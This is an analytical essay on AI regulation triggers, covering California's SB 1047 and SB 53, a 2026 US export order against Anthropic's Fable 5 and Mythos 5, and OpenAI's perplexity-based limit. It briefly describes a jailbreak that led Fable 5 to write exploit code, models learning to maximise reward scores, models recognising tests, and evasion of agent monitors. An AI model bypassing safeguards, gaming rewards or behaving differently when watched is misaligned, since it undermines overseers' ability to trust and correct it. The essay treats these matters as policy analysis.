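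Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also said that it ignored whether a model was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", a phrase that Casper and colleagues quote. His objection to judging models by size looks stronger now that Kaplan has published Anthropic's figures.

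A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but dropped the duty to hold models back. The largest developers must publish their safety policies, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is a similar form of process regulation but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident.

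Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047 but supported the two later laws. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have regulated the wrong things. He expected disclosure to reveal the dangers, so that lawmakers could then write precise rules. He thinks it is now time to write those rules, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview showed what a model could do to computer security.

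He compares AI to aircraft, which have to pass inspection before they carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. To stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, Anthropic proposes a system for rating and assigning evaluators.

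Early in 2026, before this essay, Shakeel Hashim's Transformer article *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* had criticised Amodei's step-by-step approach. Amodei expected extremely powerful AI within one or two years but wanted to begin with disclosure laws. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Hashim asked why a strict law would take less than a year when this light one had taken so long.

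Amodei's call for compulsory tests answers the charge that his proposals were timid, but not the one about timing. In June he still thought that powerful AI might be a year or two away, and he wrote that Congress could take several years to act. If both estimates are right, the law he wants would pass only after the systems it is meant to cover had been built. On 30 November he was again calling for a law on independent testing, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

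Another criticism is that the proposals serve Anthropic's own interests. Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) that the company already pays for extensive testing, so a law would add little to its costs but would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers. They also think a reputation for safety would help Anthropic sell shares to the public.

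The detailed proposal would exempt most of the small developers they mention, because it applies only to developers that exceed the computing threshold and also either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A rival of Anthropic's size that tests less would still face higher costs than Anthropic. This would give Anthropic an advantage, but a law that the public badly needed would do the same.

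### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Within days of Amodei's essay, the American government blocked two of Anthropic's models without following any of the procedure he had proposed. On 9 June 2026 the company released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

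Lutnick cited a power to place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown describes both in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). News agencies disagreed about how much he explained. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), treats the risk of diversion as his reason. Bloomberg's report there, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, says he cited the laws without saying why the restrictions were necessary.

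The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws for them and written code to exploit one. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that recalling models for such findings would halt almost all new releases. But an administration official blamed the company's response to the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

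Anthropic later repeated the Amazon test on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Every model it tried, including much weaker ones and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order could not have kept this ability from Chinese intelligence. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, mentions other risks that neither side has disclosed.

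On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

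The order's legal basis remained doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the department had said for years that using software remotely was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department this power. One of Anthropic's customers sued. According to S&P Global (2026), an official told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none had needed to. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the order as part of an ad hoc system of regulation.

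The episode shows that a government can act on a warning within days if it has, or claims, the legal power. But no condition for a recall had been fixed in advance, so Anthropic could not have known that this finding would lead to one, even though it had tested Fable 5 with the government before release. The company admits that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is drafting one that scores how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic's results would give the Amazon technique a low score for how much it adds to existing tools.

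### A limit based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers across the industry agree on limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Eight days later Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and they want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

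Their main measure is perplexity, which is another way of expressing the pretraining loss. If a model gives the correct tokens (words or parts of words) the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If OpenAI's published losses use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 2.7 and GPT-4 had one of about 2.5, while a loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the loss of about 0.70 at which OpenAI expects new abilities is a projection, not the proposed limit.

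Perplexity has one clear advantage over computing as a trigger. If a better method trains an equally good model with a tenth of the computing, the model falls below a computing threshold, but its perplexity is the same. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently.

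Kaplan's main objection, published on 4 December, is that perplexity ignores what happens after pretraining. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index that combines many tests of ability. These are the figures IT之家 gives:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

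A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If the rewards in that training are badly designed, a model may learn to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's tests, models with more pretraining had lower scores for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan concedes that the larger models may just have been better at noticing that they were being tested.

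Both of OpenAI's texts combine perplexity with other evaluations, whereas these objections are decisive against perplexity as the only limit. The proposal's gaps are a more serious problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki did not specify the milestone for passing a limit, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI also measures the loss on its own private code, so no rival can repeat the measurement. An independent body could test every company's models on the same secret text, if the companies gave it access.

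Kaplan would rather combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also have outside auditors work inside the companies and developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. His list is harder to game than a single number but leaves more to judgement, and he too sets no level at which a company would have to stop.

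### Four demands on a trigger

A useful trigger has to come before the damage, be measurable, be hard to game and leave time to act. The table applies the first three criteria to triggers that companies or governments have proposed or used.

| Condition | Before the damage? | Measurable? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes | Partly; efficient training stays below it |
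| Perplexity | Yes | Within one company | No |
| Tests for a dangerous ability | Yes, if they come before release | For some abilities | Partly; models may recognise a test |
| AI's share of AI research | Probably | Only by judgement | No, if the company rates itself |
| Unemployment rate | No | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's plan for job losses ties government action to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, the government would offer measures such as wage insurance and training subsidies; at around 10%, it would expand unemployment benefits; and above historic highs, it would consider a universal basic income. The rate measures harm that has already happened and does not show the cause. In April 2020, for example, it passed 14% in the United States because of the pandemic. These faults matter little for a policy that helps people after they lose their jobs, but they would defeat a policy meant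 to prevent the losses.

Anthropic proposed three measurements of AI progress in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The first is AI's share of AI research. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Another is the share of research computing that goes to safety, which was 6% in one week of July. The remaining one concerns the monitoring of AI agents. Anthropic's monitors blocked one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions. A policy trigger based on that rate would be hard to interpret, since a low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss bad behavior.

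A policy may not trigger action even when its condition has been met. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Words like "dramatic" leave the decision to whoever applies them. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, but outsiders could have judged whether that was enough if the policy had included a number.

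The fourth demand, time to act, depends as much on how fast the response is as on the sign. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous once it can complete projects that take a person a month, or 160 working hours, and that its time horizon doubles every 131 days. A government sets its trigger at 80 hours, half the dangerous level, and starts writing a law when a model reaches it. AI reaches the dangerous level 131 days later. If the law takes two years, the time horizon will have grown to about 3,800 hours by then, 24 times the dangerous level.

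To be in time, the trigger has to be at 160/2^(L/131) hours, where L is the length of the response in days.

| Response | Time it takes | Latest useful trigger |
|---|---|---|
| An order under an existing law | 2 months | 116 hours |
| A fast new law | 1 year | 23 hours |
| A slower new law | 2 years | 3.4 hours |
| As long as from ChatGPT to SB 53 | 34 months | 40 minutes |

OpenAI's o1 reached a time horizon of 40 minutes on METR's tasks in December 2024, when few people would have accepted that as a sign that models would come to handle month-long projects. A government that sets its trigger that low is in practice acting on the projection, with the same risk of a false alarm. If it passes the law first and only has to issue the order later, it can wait until models reach 116 hours. METR would then need longer tasks, because it cannot measure precisely above 16 hours.
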